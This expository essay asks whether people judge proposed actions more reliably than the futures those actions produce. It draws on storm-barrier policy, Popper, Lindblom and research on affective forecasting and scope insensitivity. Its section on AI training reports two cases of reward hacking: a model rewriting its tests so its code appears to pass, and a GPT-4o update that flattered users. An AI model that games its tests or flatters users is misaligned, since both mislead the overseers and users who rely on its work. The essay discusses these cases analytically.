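# Are people more reliable judges of proposed actions than of the futures those actions produce?

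## Two kinds of judgment and what would make one more reliable

A person can judge a plan by the proposed action or by the state of the world that the action should bring about. The two judgments often differ, so it matters which one a government or a company follows. Political theorists argued over this in the middle of the twentieth century. The question came up again when AI companies began to train their systems on human ratings, because people can rate either what a system does or what results from it.

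Virginia Beach now faces such a choice. The US Army Corps of Engineers wants to build a storm surge barrier with five gates, jetties, floodwalls and dunes at the mouth of the Lynnhaven River. The project would cost $3.8 billion, of which the city would owe roughly $850 million, according to All Virginia News' *Army Corps proposes $3.8 billion storm surge barrier at Lynnhaven Inlet* (2026). Flooding through the inlet threatens an estimated 63,000 structures, and the Corps' project manager says one severe storm could cause up to $4 billion in damage.

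Suppose the city surveys its residents twice. In the first survey, it describes the barrier and its price and asks whether to go ahead. In the second, it describes Virginia Beach thirty years from now, with gates across the inlet, boats still passing under the bridge, dry streets after storms and a debt nearly paid off, and asks how good a place that would be to live. A resident can reject the project, perhaps because they doubt that the gates will work, and still admire the city described in the second survey.

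The first questionnaire collects action judgments, which are people's verdicts on a proposed action before anyone knows its results. The second collects end-state judgments, which are people's verdicts on a described or shown state of the world, whatever action led to it.

### Four senses of "reliable"

A judgment is accurate if it matches the truth about what is being judged. It is stable if the same person gives the same answer later. Researchers measure stability by test-retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's answers to the same question at two times. A judgment is agreed on if different judges reach the same verdict. It is hard to manipulate if someone with an interest in the answer cannot shift it without changing the facts.

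A judgment can have some of these properties and lack the rest. For example, a resident who opposes every public work on principle has perfectly stable judgments, but they are often wrong. A thousand residents who have read the same misleading brochure may agree completely and still be wrong.

Accuracy is the hardest of the four to measure. Whether a barrier will hold back a given storm is a factual question that can eventually be checked, but nobody can directly measure how good the protected city would be. Researchers have to choose a stand-in for the truth, such as how people feel once they live in the new conditions, or what the judge would say with more time and information. Any finding that people misjudge futures therefore depends on how good that stand-in is.

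A dispute in Miami shows how hard it can be to tell manipulation from information. In 2021 Miami-Dade County rejected a $4.6 billion U.S. Army Corps of Engineers plan that included walls of up to 20 feet, as the Miami Herald reported in *Miami-Dade rejects coastal walls. It's back to drawing board for hurricane protection*. A downtown development agency had commissioned pictures of the future waterfront that showed graffiti on the concrete and trash floating in brown water. The same designers also drew an alternative with mangroves and planted islands. *Uproar Causes U.S. Army Corps of Engineers to Rethink Miami Storm Protection* (Green, 2022) calls these images key to the Corps' change of course. The designer, Aida Curtis, told Green that the bleak pictures were realistic and that people had not grasped how tall the walls would be. The pictures may have corrected a real misunderstanding,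 even though a party to the dispute chose what went into them. They also weren't the only factor in the decision. The Miami Herald reports objections that people could understand without pictures, such as that an eight-foot wall in Miami Shores would have left hundreds of homes on the unprotected side.

### What goes into each judgment

A simple model helps to locate the errors. Write J(a) for a person's action judgment of an action a:

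J(a) = Σₛ q(s|a) · u(s) + d(a) + error

The sum runs over the possible results s. Here q(s|a) is the judge's estimate of the probability that action a leads to s, and u(s) is the value the judge gives to that result. Estimating q is the prediction step, and settling on u is the valuation step. The term d(a) is the value the judge gives to the act itself, apart from its results. For example, a resident might object to forcing families out of their homes to make room for a floodwall, no matter how well the wall works. The error term covers mood, inattention and other noise.

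An end-state judgment has fewer parts:

E(description) = u(description) + error

Nobody has to predict anything here, since the description states the result. The description also leaves out the act, unless it mentions how the city got there, so an end-state judgment omits d(a). That makes the judgment worse if d(a) reflects something that matters, such as a broken promise to the displaced families, but better if d(a) reflects only dislike of the unfamiliar.

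If the barrier's true chance of success is 0.6, success is worth 100, failure is worth nothing, and the act has no value of its own, then the correct verdict is 0.6 × 100 = 60. The table shows the verdicts five judges would give if their forecasts and valuations had different errors but no noise.

| Judge | Believed chance of success | Value given to success | Action judgment | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
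| Right on both counts | 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Too confident in the barrier | 0.8 | 100 | 80 | +20 |
| Too fond of the result | 0.6 | 130 | 78 | +18 |
| Both at once | 0.8 | 130 | 104 | +44 |
| Too fond of the result, too doubtful of the barrier | 0.46 | 130 | 59.8 | −0.2 |

The fourth judge is off by 44: 20 from the forecast, 18 from the valuation and 6 more because the two mistakes multiply. The fifth judge is almost exactly right, by luck. Someone who looked only at verdicts could not tell this judge from the first, and would be surprised by the judge's next verdict if it concerned a barrier whose chances the judge happened to know.

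An action judgment that people reach by forecasting therefore carries the errors of both steps. An end-state judgment avoids the forecasting errors, but it does not settle what to do, because someone still has to estimate how likely the barrier is to produce the described city. If a competent engineer supplies the correct probability of 0.6 and the resident values success at 130, the result is 78, which is more accurate than 104. This advantage disappears if the forecaster is less accurate than the resident. The economist Robin Hanson's proposal to vote on values and bet on beliefs relies on a similar division of labour.

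What the judge compares also matters, because errors in valuing outcomes do little harm when the options are different means to the same end and most harm when they lead to different outcomes. Suppose a judge values a protected city at 130 when its true value is 100, and must choose between two barrier designs, one with a 0.6 chance of protecting the city and the other with a 0.5 chance. The judge scores them 78 and 65 and correctly picks the first, since the inflated value raises both scores in proportion. But if the alternative to the better barrier is a programme of raising houses that is certain to yield a result worth 70, the same judge wrongly picks the barrier, scoring it 78 when its true worth is 60.

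So action judgments can be more reliable overall only if people do something other than forecast an action's results badly and then value them badly. They might skip the forecast and rely on rules or past experience with similar acts. They might also value near and familiar results more accurately than the distant ones included in a description of the future.

A verdict mixes beliefs with values, which can mislead anyone who tries to learn from it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) studies a common set-up in which a person watches two clips of an AI agent's behaviour, each ending before the task is over, and picks the better one. In its example, a robot has to reach a treasure on a grid quickly, and each step carries a penalty of 1. Clip A shows the robot taking one step to the left edge, and clip B shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. A person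 who wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right will prefer A. An agent that assumes the person understands the grid correctly may then wrongly conclude that the person likes the left edge for its own sake.

Marklund and Van Roy's remedy is to score each clip as the reward earned within it plus V, the person's own estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow. They prove that a reward function that explains the person's choices this way also ranks complete futures as the person would. The proof assumes that some reward function represents the person's preferences over futures, and that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The second assumption is demanding because it requires the person to forecast a continuation and then value it consistently, and someone who judges by habit or by dislike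 of a particular move may do neither.

### Popper and Lindblom on judging reforms

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument for trusting people with limited reforms but not with visions of an ideal society. In a 1940 lecture, which leontrolski reposted in *Karl Popper on rewrites* (2022), he contrasted Utopian politicians with piecemeal reformers. The Utopian first draws up a blueprint of the ideal society and then looks for steps that lead there. The piecemeal reformer looks for the most urgent evil and tries to remove it.

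Popper's first reason is complexity. Few people, or none, could judge whether a blueprint for a whole society would work, whether it would improve anything or what suffering it would involve. A blueprint for a single institution, such as health insurance or an arbitration court, is much simpler, and if it goes wrong, the damage is small and fairly easy to repair. Popper adds that people learn to plan by making such repairs. An engineer can design an entire factory on paper only because earlier engineers learned from their mistakes on individual machines.

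The second ground is that a grand design takes so long to carry out that ideals will change before it is finished. People who then adjust their course to the new ideal may find that their earlier steps led away from it, and they have no guarantee that the new ideal will last any longer. In the terms used above, u is unstable over the period the plan requires.

In his 1948 essay *Utopia and Violence*, Popper argues that people can settle by discussion which evils are most pressing far more easily than they can settle what a perfect society looks like. People who suffer from poverty, unemployment or disease can describe what they suffer, and others can listen and check, whereas we know ideal goods "only from our dreams and from the dreams of our poets and prophets". When argument cannot decide between ideals, Popper expected their supporters to turn to force and propaganda, partly to defeat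 rivals and partly to stop their own side from changing its mind.

These arguments bear on accuracy, stability and agreement. Together they make a strong case against trusting judgments of remote ideals, but a weaker case for trusting judgments of actions as such. Popper's piecemeal reform differs from the Utopian blueprint in being small as well as in being an action, and its smallness is much of the reason people can judge it. Abolishing all private property overnight is also an action, but Popper would have thought nobody fit to judge it. The judgment he trusts most, the sufferer's verdict on present misery, is about a state of the world, though one that people are living in rather than one described to them.

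The political scientist Charles Lindblom came closer to defending the direct judgment of actions. In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an official who must make policy on inflation. Under the textbook method, which Lindblom calls the root method, the official would rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, then list all possible policies and work out which achieves the most. Under the alternative, the branch method, the official takes a simple aim such as level prices, considers a few other goals and disregards most of the rest.

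The two methods imply different tests of a good policy. Under the root method, a policy is good if it attains a stated objective, so people who disagree about objectives have no test. Under the branch method, the test is whether they agree on the policy. Lindblom gives the example of old-age insurance in the US Congress, in a passage that a marketing blog reposted as *The Test of 'Good' Policy (3b)* (2012). By his account, liberals and conservatives both wanted to extend it, liberals to strengthen federal welfare programmes and conservatives to weaken union demands for private pensions. Labour mediators similarly reported that parties who could not agree on criteria for a settlement could agree on specific proposals.

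The model shows how this can happen. Suppose the liberal values stronger welfare programmes at 8 and weaker union demands at −1, while the conservative values them at −3 and 8. If both expect the extension to produce both results, the liberal scores it at 7 and the conservative at 5, so both vote for it. If Congress had asked them to rate the two results separately, they would have disagreed about both.

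Something similar happened recently in Miami-Dade, where the walls had little support but residents and politicians liked many of the plan's other parts, including raising private homes. Staletovich (2026) reports in *Army Corps to elevate another 3,200 homes under latest Miami-Dade storm plan* that the Corps has since split the plan into phases and Congress has approved the first. The county did not need a shared picture of its future coast to get that far.

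One objection is that people can agree on a bad policy. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a teaching summary of the article, points out that the branch method neglects important outcomes, alternatives and values, which makes such agreement more likely. Lindblom answered that objectives also have no ultimate validity beyond people's agreement on them, so both methods rest on agreement. That is a fair reply about values, but it does not help with prediction, because a barrier can fail in a storm even if every councillor voted for it.

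### Why the question matters for training AI

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a score for it and becomes more likely to produce outputs that scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the score is based on people's judgments. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure for language models. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers that people have written. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. In one pair from a public dataset, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One answer names Jacob Zuma. The other says it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update and suggests checking a recent source. The human judge preferred the second answer.

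From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score r. The standard assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A gap of zero gives even odds, and a gap of 1 gives about 73 percent. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to increase its expected score minus a penalty for moving too far from its starting version. They include the penalty because the reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgment, built from noisy choices by people who disagree with one another, and a language model trained on the score alone may exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

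That failure is called reward hacking, which means earning a high training score through behaviour the designers did not want. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* lists needlessly long answers, flattery and the exploitation of code as examples.

According to that 2026 paper, the problem arises because reward models rely on features that merely correlate with good work, so training makes the score diverge from the real objective.

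Both kinds of judgment are open to it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to this behavior. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked the update, so OpenAI released it. The company withdrew it days later. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users who give advice a thumbs-up usually haven't yet lived with the results of following it, so these ratings were largely action judgments.

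*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports the opposite case. In its experiments, a model earns reward when its code passes a set of tests. During training, the model learns without prompting to rewrite the tests, and the displayed result is then a perfect pass. Someone judging only that result would approve, but would probably object if shown the proposed edit to the test file.

Training also pushes a system toward the mistakes of its evaluator (the person or stand-in model whose verdict trains it), which an ordinary opinion poll does not do. Suppose the evaluator rates nine possible answers correctly, all at 60 or below, but rates a tenth at 104 when it is worth 40. The average error is only 6.4 points, yet a system that maximises the rating will give the tenth answer every time. In training, an evaluator's resistance to manipulation therefore matters more than its accuracy on a typical case.

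Researchers disagree about whether people should judge an AI's actions or their outcomes. One proposal is to build approval-directed agents, which take whichever action an overseer would rate most highly. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, favour judging outcomes. They assume that for many tasks people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. They also want to allow for moves like the one the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which no human would have recommended and which changed the course of the game. They acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where the answer alone gives an evaluator little information. But they compare judging an outcome with producing the behaviour oneself, not with judging a behaviour that someone else proposes, which may be easier or harder than either.

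## How people judge a described future

A resident who reads a description of Virginia Beach in thirty years does not have to forecast anything, but can still misjudge how good that future would be. People often judge a described place by imagining themselves in it and asking how they would feel. When the description contains quantities, such as the number of houses that stay dry, they also have to judge how much those quantities are worth. Psychologists and economists reported large errors in both tasks in the 1990s, and critics have since argued that part of the error came from how researchers asked their questions.

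### Predicting how a change will feel

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own future feelings an affective forecast. According to the Happier Lives Institute's review *Affective forecasting*, people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad. They are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. They tend to overestimate both, an error called the impact bias.

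In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) studied academics at the University of Texas at Austin. They asked 33 assistant professors to predict how happy they would be in general, on a scale from 1 to 7, at various times after winning or failing to win tenure (a permanent post). They then asked 67 people who had already gone through the tenure decision how happy they were.

| Time since decision | Outcome | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
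|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 years | Won tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| 1–5 years | Denied tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| 6–10 years | Won tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| 6–10 years | Denied tenure | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected the decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years. Among people who had lived through it, the difference was about half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The forecasts for the later years were about right, so the assistant professors knew that this kind of disappointment fades but underestimated how quickly.

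The largest error is also the least well supported, because only seven of the respondents had been denied tenure in the previous five years. The study also compares different people instead of following the same people over time. Those who would have suffered most from being denied may have worked hardest to avoid it, so the people who were denied may have been those who minded less.

Gilbert and colleagues recognised that problem and ran another study that followed the same people over time. They questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station during the 1994 election for governor of Texas and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, had predicted that their happiness a month after a defeat would be 4.07. A month later they reported 5.33, slightly above the 5.00 they had given on election day. They had not expected to change their minds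 about the winner, George W. Bush, but they had come to think better of him before he took office.

The researchers attribute much of the bias to what they call immune neglect. People don't foresee that they will explain away their failures and find merits in whatever they are stuck with. This would explain why people in the first three studies overestimated their bad feelings by a fair margin and their good feelings hardly at all, since nobody needs to defend themselves against good news. The researchers concede that the difference could also have arisen because the bad events in their studies were bigger than the good ones.

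Another cause is focalism. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) define it as people's tendency to overestimate how much they will think about an event and to underestimate how much other events will affect their thoughts and feelings. A football fan who imagines the week after a big win thinks about the win and forgets the deadlines at work.

Descriptions of other places produce a similar error. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in southern California. Some students rated their satisfaction with their own lives from −5 to +5. Others rated the life of a student who shared their values and interests but attended one of the other universities.

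Students in California and the Midwest differed by 0.01 points in satisfaction with their own lives, after adjustment for demographic differences. But when they rated other people's lives, Midwesterners rated students in California 0.57 points higher than students in the Midwest, and Californians put the gap at 0.64 points.

The students correctly expected people in California to be much happier with their climate. Students there rated their climate 2.35 points higher than students in the Midwest rated theirs. But they wrongly assumed that climate matters a lot to how satisfied people are with life as a whole. Students who rated a life in the other region also gave climate more importance than students who rated a life in their own region. Once the researchers allowed for the expected difference in satisfaction with climate, they could no longer detect an expected difference in overall satisfaction.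 They call this a focusing illusion, in which people who judge a whole while attending to one part of it give that part too much weight.

Schkade and Kahneman wanted to know how well people can judge the effect of a changed climate on the well-being of future generations, and they suspected that people would exaggerate it. The Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies fund, paid for the study. Its results do not carry over easily to the worst effects of a warmer climate. A Michigan winter is unpleasant for a student, but losing a home to a flood is far worse, and the paper notes in a footnote that focusing on something distorts judgment less when it really is important.

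Two groups can also rate their lives equally even if one group's lives are better. A student in Los Angeles may compare their life with those of other Californians, and so give a 3 to a life that a student in Ohio would rate a 4. If so, part of the apparent error in people's judgments comes from using these ratings to measure how good the lives are.

### The dispute over the impact bias

In most studies of the impact bias, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be in general some time afterwards. Later they ask the same people, or others who have experienced the event, how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people misunderstand the first question. Someone who has just imagined losing an election may predict how they will feel about the loss instead. The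 researchers would then be comparing a forecast of feelings about the event with a report of general happiness.

In one study, 394 students who had a favourite in the 2008 US presidential election predicted, three weeks before the vote, how they would feel if Barack Obama won. Half predicted how happy they would feel in general, and half predicted how happy they would feel about his winning. The wording made almost no difference. Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 and 7.50 on a scale from 1 to 9, and supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted 3.01 and 3.06.

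How closely students' forecasts matched their later reports depended heavily on the wording of the later question. Students asked about their general happiness in the days after Obama's victory were much less affected than they had predicted, especially McCain's supporters. Students asked how they felt about the victory gave answers close to their forecasts, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had expected. The correlation between forecast and report was 0.30 for general happiness and 0.89 for feelings about the election.

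Another study asked people how they had understood the forecasting question. Depending on the wording of the options, 75 or 81 percent of those who had answered the general question said they thought it was about their feelings towards the election result.

Levine and colleagues then tried to remove the misunderstanding. Students predicted how they would feel in general during the week after receiving an exam grade. Some first predicted how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made them less likely to read the general question as another question about the grade. Among students whose grades were lower than they had expected, the average overestimate fell from 1.94 points to 0.63.

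The exam study also shows that individual forecasts can be much less accurate than the group average. On average, students who got a lower grade than expected predicted that they would rate their happiness about it at 4.34, and they later rated it at 4.04. But the correlation between individual students' forecasts and their later feelings was only 0.31. A group's average forecast can therefore be nearly right while many of its members are wrong in opposite directions. This is a reason to collect end-state judgments from many people rather than one.

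Finally, the researchers combined 84 earlier studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. When participants were asked about their feelings after a delay, their forecasts exceeded their later reports by 0.80 standard deviations for general feelings, a large difference, and by 0.37 for feelings about the event. When they were asked straight after the event, the gap was 0.16 for general feelings and practically zero for feelings about the event.

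Wilson and Gilbert, two of the psychologists whose work had established the bias, objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They argued that the review left out many studies that contradicted its claim, used a faulty classification, miscoded some of the studies it included and combined conditions designed to have opposite effects. They also offered other explanations for the new experiments' results. For example, the extra questions in the exam study might have made students think about the rest of their lives, which would reduce focalism rather than correct a misunderstanding.

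Wilson and Gilbert's corrections change some estimates of the impact bias considerably, as Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) report in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. The recoding raises the estimate for immediate questions about the event from about zero to 0.50. Leaving out the conditions designed to reduce the bias raises the estimate for delayed questions about the event from 0.37 to 0.53. Each estimate rests on only seven studies, so a few coding decisions can change it substantially. Levine and colleagues reject most of the recoding, but they also show that the bias remains larger for delayed questions about general feelings even if most of the recoding is accepted. On the exam study, they reply that students who answered the extra questions did not expect to think about their grades any less than the other students did.

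One disagreement was over what counts as a delay. In an earlier experiment by Gilbert's group, people read a newspaper article about a child's death, then answered two questions about how well written and absorbing it was before reporting their feelings. Wilson and Gilbert thought it absurd to call this a delay. Levine and colleagues ran a similar experiment to test whether answering the questions first mattered. People who had read only a summary predicted that they would rate their bad feelings at 4.92 out of 9. Readers of the full article gave ratings of 4.33 immediately afterwards, 3.41 after the questions about the writing and 2.93 after a two-minute neutral video.

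This result partly supports both sides. The immediate forecast was close, and its small error could be chance. But a feeling that loses a third of its strength during a two-minute video will have very little effect on the rest of the day, and people who expect more are making a real mistake. Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how long and how often an event will affect them, and cite the original researchers' explanations, which are focalism and the failure to foresee adaptation.

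Later research supports that division. People who made forecasts about exam grades and an election predicted the intensity of their feelings about the event better than they predicted how often they would have those feelings or what their overall mood would be. Some disagreement remains. In most studies published between 2019 and 2023, people overestimated their bad feelings, but underestimates of good feelings were about as common as overestimates. Runners, for instance, overestimated how nervous they would be during a race and underestimated how proud they would be. Some researchers ask about single emotions such as fear and others ask how pleasant people feel overall, but nobody has yet shown how much of the disagreement this difference explains.

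How much this evidence counts against end-state judgments depends on which feelings measure the worth of a future. Levine and colleagues cite research in which people recorded their feelings in electronic diaries a few months before and a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their everyday feelings did not change, yet they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger about the attacks. A prediction of lasting distress would have been wrong about everyday mood, but that would be a strange reason to think the attacks hardly worth preventing. In their reply, Levine and colleagues make the same point about parents who have lost a child, who would not let their other children play in traffic just because they learned that their own general mood had recovered.

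The two standards can rank futures differently. In a city with a noisy road under every bedroom window, the noise may lower people's mood every day without giving them much to think about. In a city that lost a neighbourhood to a flood ten years ago, people may be cheerful on most days and grieve on a few. People seem fairly good at anticipating the grief but poor at anticipating how much of ordinary life it will leave untouched. Residents who are asked to judge a future by imagining how they would feel in it will probably judge only its most striking features.

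### How much the numbers count

Descriptions of the future often contain quantities, but people can value a good almost the same however much of it there is. This is called scope insensitivity, and the best-known evidence for it comes from the legal dispute over the Exxon Valdez tanker's 1989 oil spill in Alaska. The state commissioned a survey to put a money value on the damage. The survey used contingent valuation, in which researchers ask people what they would pay for something that nobody sells, such as an unspoiled coast. Exxon paid for research into whether such surveys can be trusted.

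Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) reported an Exxon-funded study in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. They told shoppers in Atlanta that migrating waterfowl die when they land on ponds of waste oil, and asked how much their households would pay to cover the ponds with nets. Some read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

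Suppose the payment grows as some power of the number of birds. If the power were 1, a hundredfold increase in birds would raise the payment a hundredfold. The observed rise from $80 to $88 implies a power of about 0.02. A power below 1 is reasonable, because households have limited budgets and may care less about each further bird once many are safe. But it is hard to believe that the last 198,000 birds are worth only a tenth as much as the first 2,000.

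Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, explain the result by what they call judgment by prototype. A person who reads about the ponds pictures a typical victim, perhaps a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and names a sum of money that seems to match the strength of the feeling this arouses. The number of birds is not part of the picture, so it has little influence on the sum. A person who judged a future city this way would value it by picturing a typical street, and would give much the same answer whether the barrier protected 6,000 buildings or 60,000.

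A number has more influence when people have another to compare it with. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked people what they would pay for sets of dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 plus 16 more, 9 of them broken, which left 31 good pieces. People who saw only one of the sets offered about $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger. People who saw both offered about $30 for the smaller and $32 for the larger. Someone who sees a single set doesn't know whether 24 pieces is a lot, but can tell at once that broken cups are bad. Someone who sees both can easily tell that the larger set contains everything in the smaller one and more.

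Comparing options side by side therefore removes some plain mistakes, but it does not show how much more the larger quantity is worth. Someone who saw all three bird programmes would almost certainly offer more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, if only to avoid looking foolish, but the size of the increase might still be arbitrary.

Economists who defend contingent valuation think the bird study was a poor test. Hanemann (1994), in *Valuing the Environment Through Contingent Valuation*, points out that the questionnaire also described the three numbers as much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent and about 2 percent of the bird population. Shoppers who went by the percentages had good reason to treat the programmes as nearly the same size. Respondents also filled in the form in a shopping mall, whereas interviewers for the Alaskan survey visited people at home and explained the subject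 at length.

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, reviewed studies that asked separate groups to value different quantities, and found that in most of them people would pay more for the larger quantity. Insensitivity appeared mainly where the survey was brief or vague, or gave people little reason to believe that the larger programme would deliver more. Carson and Hanemann had both worked on Alaska's survey, so both sides of this argument had a stake in it.

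The critics establish that people can respond to quantity in a careful survey, but this doesn't settle whether they respond enough. A survey passes the usual test if people put a reliably higher price on the larger quantity, however small the difference. If the price grew with the 0.3 power of quantity, a hundredfold increase in quantity would raise the price about fourfold. A survey with enough respondents would easily detect that, but it wouldn't show whether fourfold was the right answer. In 1993, a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US government on such surveys. It listed inadequate responsiveness to scope among the faults that make a survey unreliable, but there is no agreed measure of what is adequate.

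Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) proposed a simple remedy in *Unit Asking*. They first ask donors what they would give to one needy child, and then what they would give to a group of, say, 20. People then tend to give more to the group, presumably because offering 20 children the same as one would look odd. Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and again found higher donations.

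*Investigating (Sequential) Unit Asking* (Maier, Caviola and colleagues, 2023) tested unit asking with groups of different sizes. The technique raised the amount people said they would give, but they did not offer more to larger groups than to smaller ones. It seems to give donations a single boost without making people more sensitive to number. That is useful to a charity, but it does little to help someone judge how much better it is to protect 60,000 buildings than 6,000.

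### What a willingness to pay measures

The shoppers in Atlanta who took part in the bird study were judging an action, since they had to say how much their households would pay for a programme. Their answers could therefore reflect doubts about the programme and feelings about paying, so the study does not establish that people cannot judge states of the world and should judge actions instead.

The amounts people offer could rise little with the number of birds saved, even if people valued the birds perfectly. A shopper may doubt that nets will save as many as 200,000 birds and mentally reduce the figure. Another may think the oil companies should pay for their own ponds and offer a token amount whatever the number. Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing Public Goods*, suggest that people who say they would contribute to a good cause are buying moral satisfaction. Someone can get that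 satisfaction from giving $80 to save birds, and it need not grow with the number saved.

A purer end-state question would leave out the programme and the payment. One group could rate how bad a winter is if 2,000 birds die in the ponds, and another group could rate a winter in which 200,000 die. If Kahneman and colleagues are right about the typical image, these ratings would also barely differ, because people use the image when they value the result. The error would then affect end-state judgments and any action judgment that people reach by valuing results. If moral satisfaction is the better explanation, the error belongs mainly to action judgments. The bird study alone cannot show which explanation is right. The California study is closer to a test of end-state judgments, since its students rated lives and did not decide whether anyone should move.

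### Distance in time and shortness of description

People can misjudge a described future because it hasn't happened yet or because they have only a short description of it. The California study isolates the second cause, since both regions already existed and students were living in them. Schkade and Kahneman found something similar when they asked 119 students about the moods of paraplegics. Students who had never known a paraplegic estimated that paraplegics were in a bad mood 43 percent of the time and a good mood 32 percent. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20 and 53 percent. The groups were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them may have contributed, but familiarity with someone's whole life seems to supply information that the word "paraplegic" leaves out.

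Even a familiar phrase can cover very different events. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of going blind, which might mean losing one's sight slowly from an inherited condition or suddenly while rescuing a child from a fire. A person who judges a short description imagines one version and may not notice that there are others.

Fuller descriptions should reduce these errors. Levine and colleagues recount that Wilson and other psychologists asked students to write down in detail how they would spend their time in the days after an important match. Students who did this made less extreme forecasts of how the result would affect them, though they still overestimated the effect. A description of Virginia Beach could include the school run and the price of groceries along with the floodgates.

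More detail about a future will not help people predict how those living in it will have changed. The Texan voters knew who George W. Bush was, but they failed to foresee that they would soon like him better. Schkade and Kahneman suggest that people judge what it is like to be in a condition by imagining what it is like to enter it, when the shock is fresh. Someone who reads a description of a gated inlet as it would be in thirty years may picture the gates going up tomorrow across a view they love, although most residents by then will never have known the place without them.

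Loewenstein and Frederick (1997), whose findings Schkade and Kahneman summarise, asked one group of people how various personal and environmental changes would affect their well-being over the next decade, and another group how matching changes had affected theirs over the past decade. The first group expected far larger effects than the second reported. A survey of people who already live behind a storm barrier would therefore give residents of Virginia Beach information that no description can. Such a survey isn't possible for a future unlike anything that anyone has lived in.

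## How people judge a proposed action

A resident can judge the Virginia Beach barrier by predicting whether the gates will work, or by relying on a feeling about projects of that kind. Researchers have mostly studied these two parts of judgment separately.

### Predicting how a proposal will turn out

Testing how well people's judgments of proposals predict results requires carrying out the proposals, including the ones the judges disliked. This is expensive, so few people have done it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did it with research ideas in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas for new ways to prompt language models, some written by researchers and the rest generated by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts did not know which were which, and they gave the AI's ideas higher scores.

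Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and gave each one an idea chosen at random within the topics they preferred. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored the papers from 1 to 10, on scales much like those the earlier experts had used.

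| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone tried them, but lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, but their lower final scores could be due to chance, because the comparison includes only 43 projects. The AI model is also several generations old, so the ranking is weak evidence about the ideas of current systems.

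The study also shows how well the experts could predict which ideas from the same source would work best. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for the AI's ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. The correlation between expected and actual excitement about the AI's ideas was −0.32, so the ideas that had excited experts most tended to turn out less exciting than the others.

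These correlations are imprecise. With 24 ideas, an observed correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.25 and 0.54. Noise in the ratings also hides part of any real relationship:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability before × reliability after)

If both sets of ratings had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.34 would appear as 0.17. The experts' judgments therefore predicted the results poorly, but the study is too small to show that the judgments had no predictive value.

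The experts' written comments suggest that many of them judged ideas without predicting whether they would work. One said that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that this was hard to predict. An idea worth 8 if it works and 2 if it fails, with a one in three chance of working, has an expected value of 4, but a judge who assumes success gives it an 8. Reviewers of the finished papers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which the earlier experts had almost entirely overlooked.

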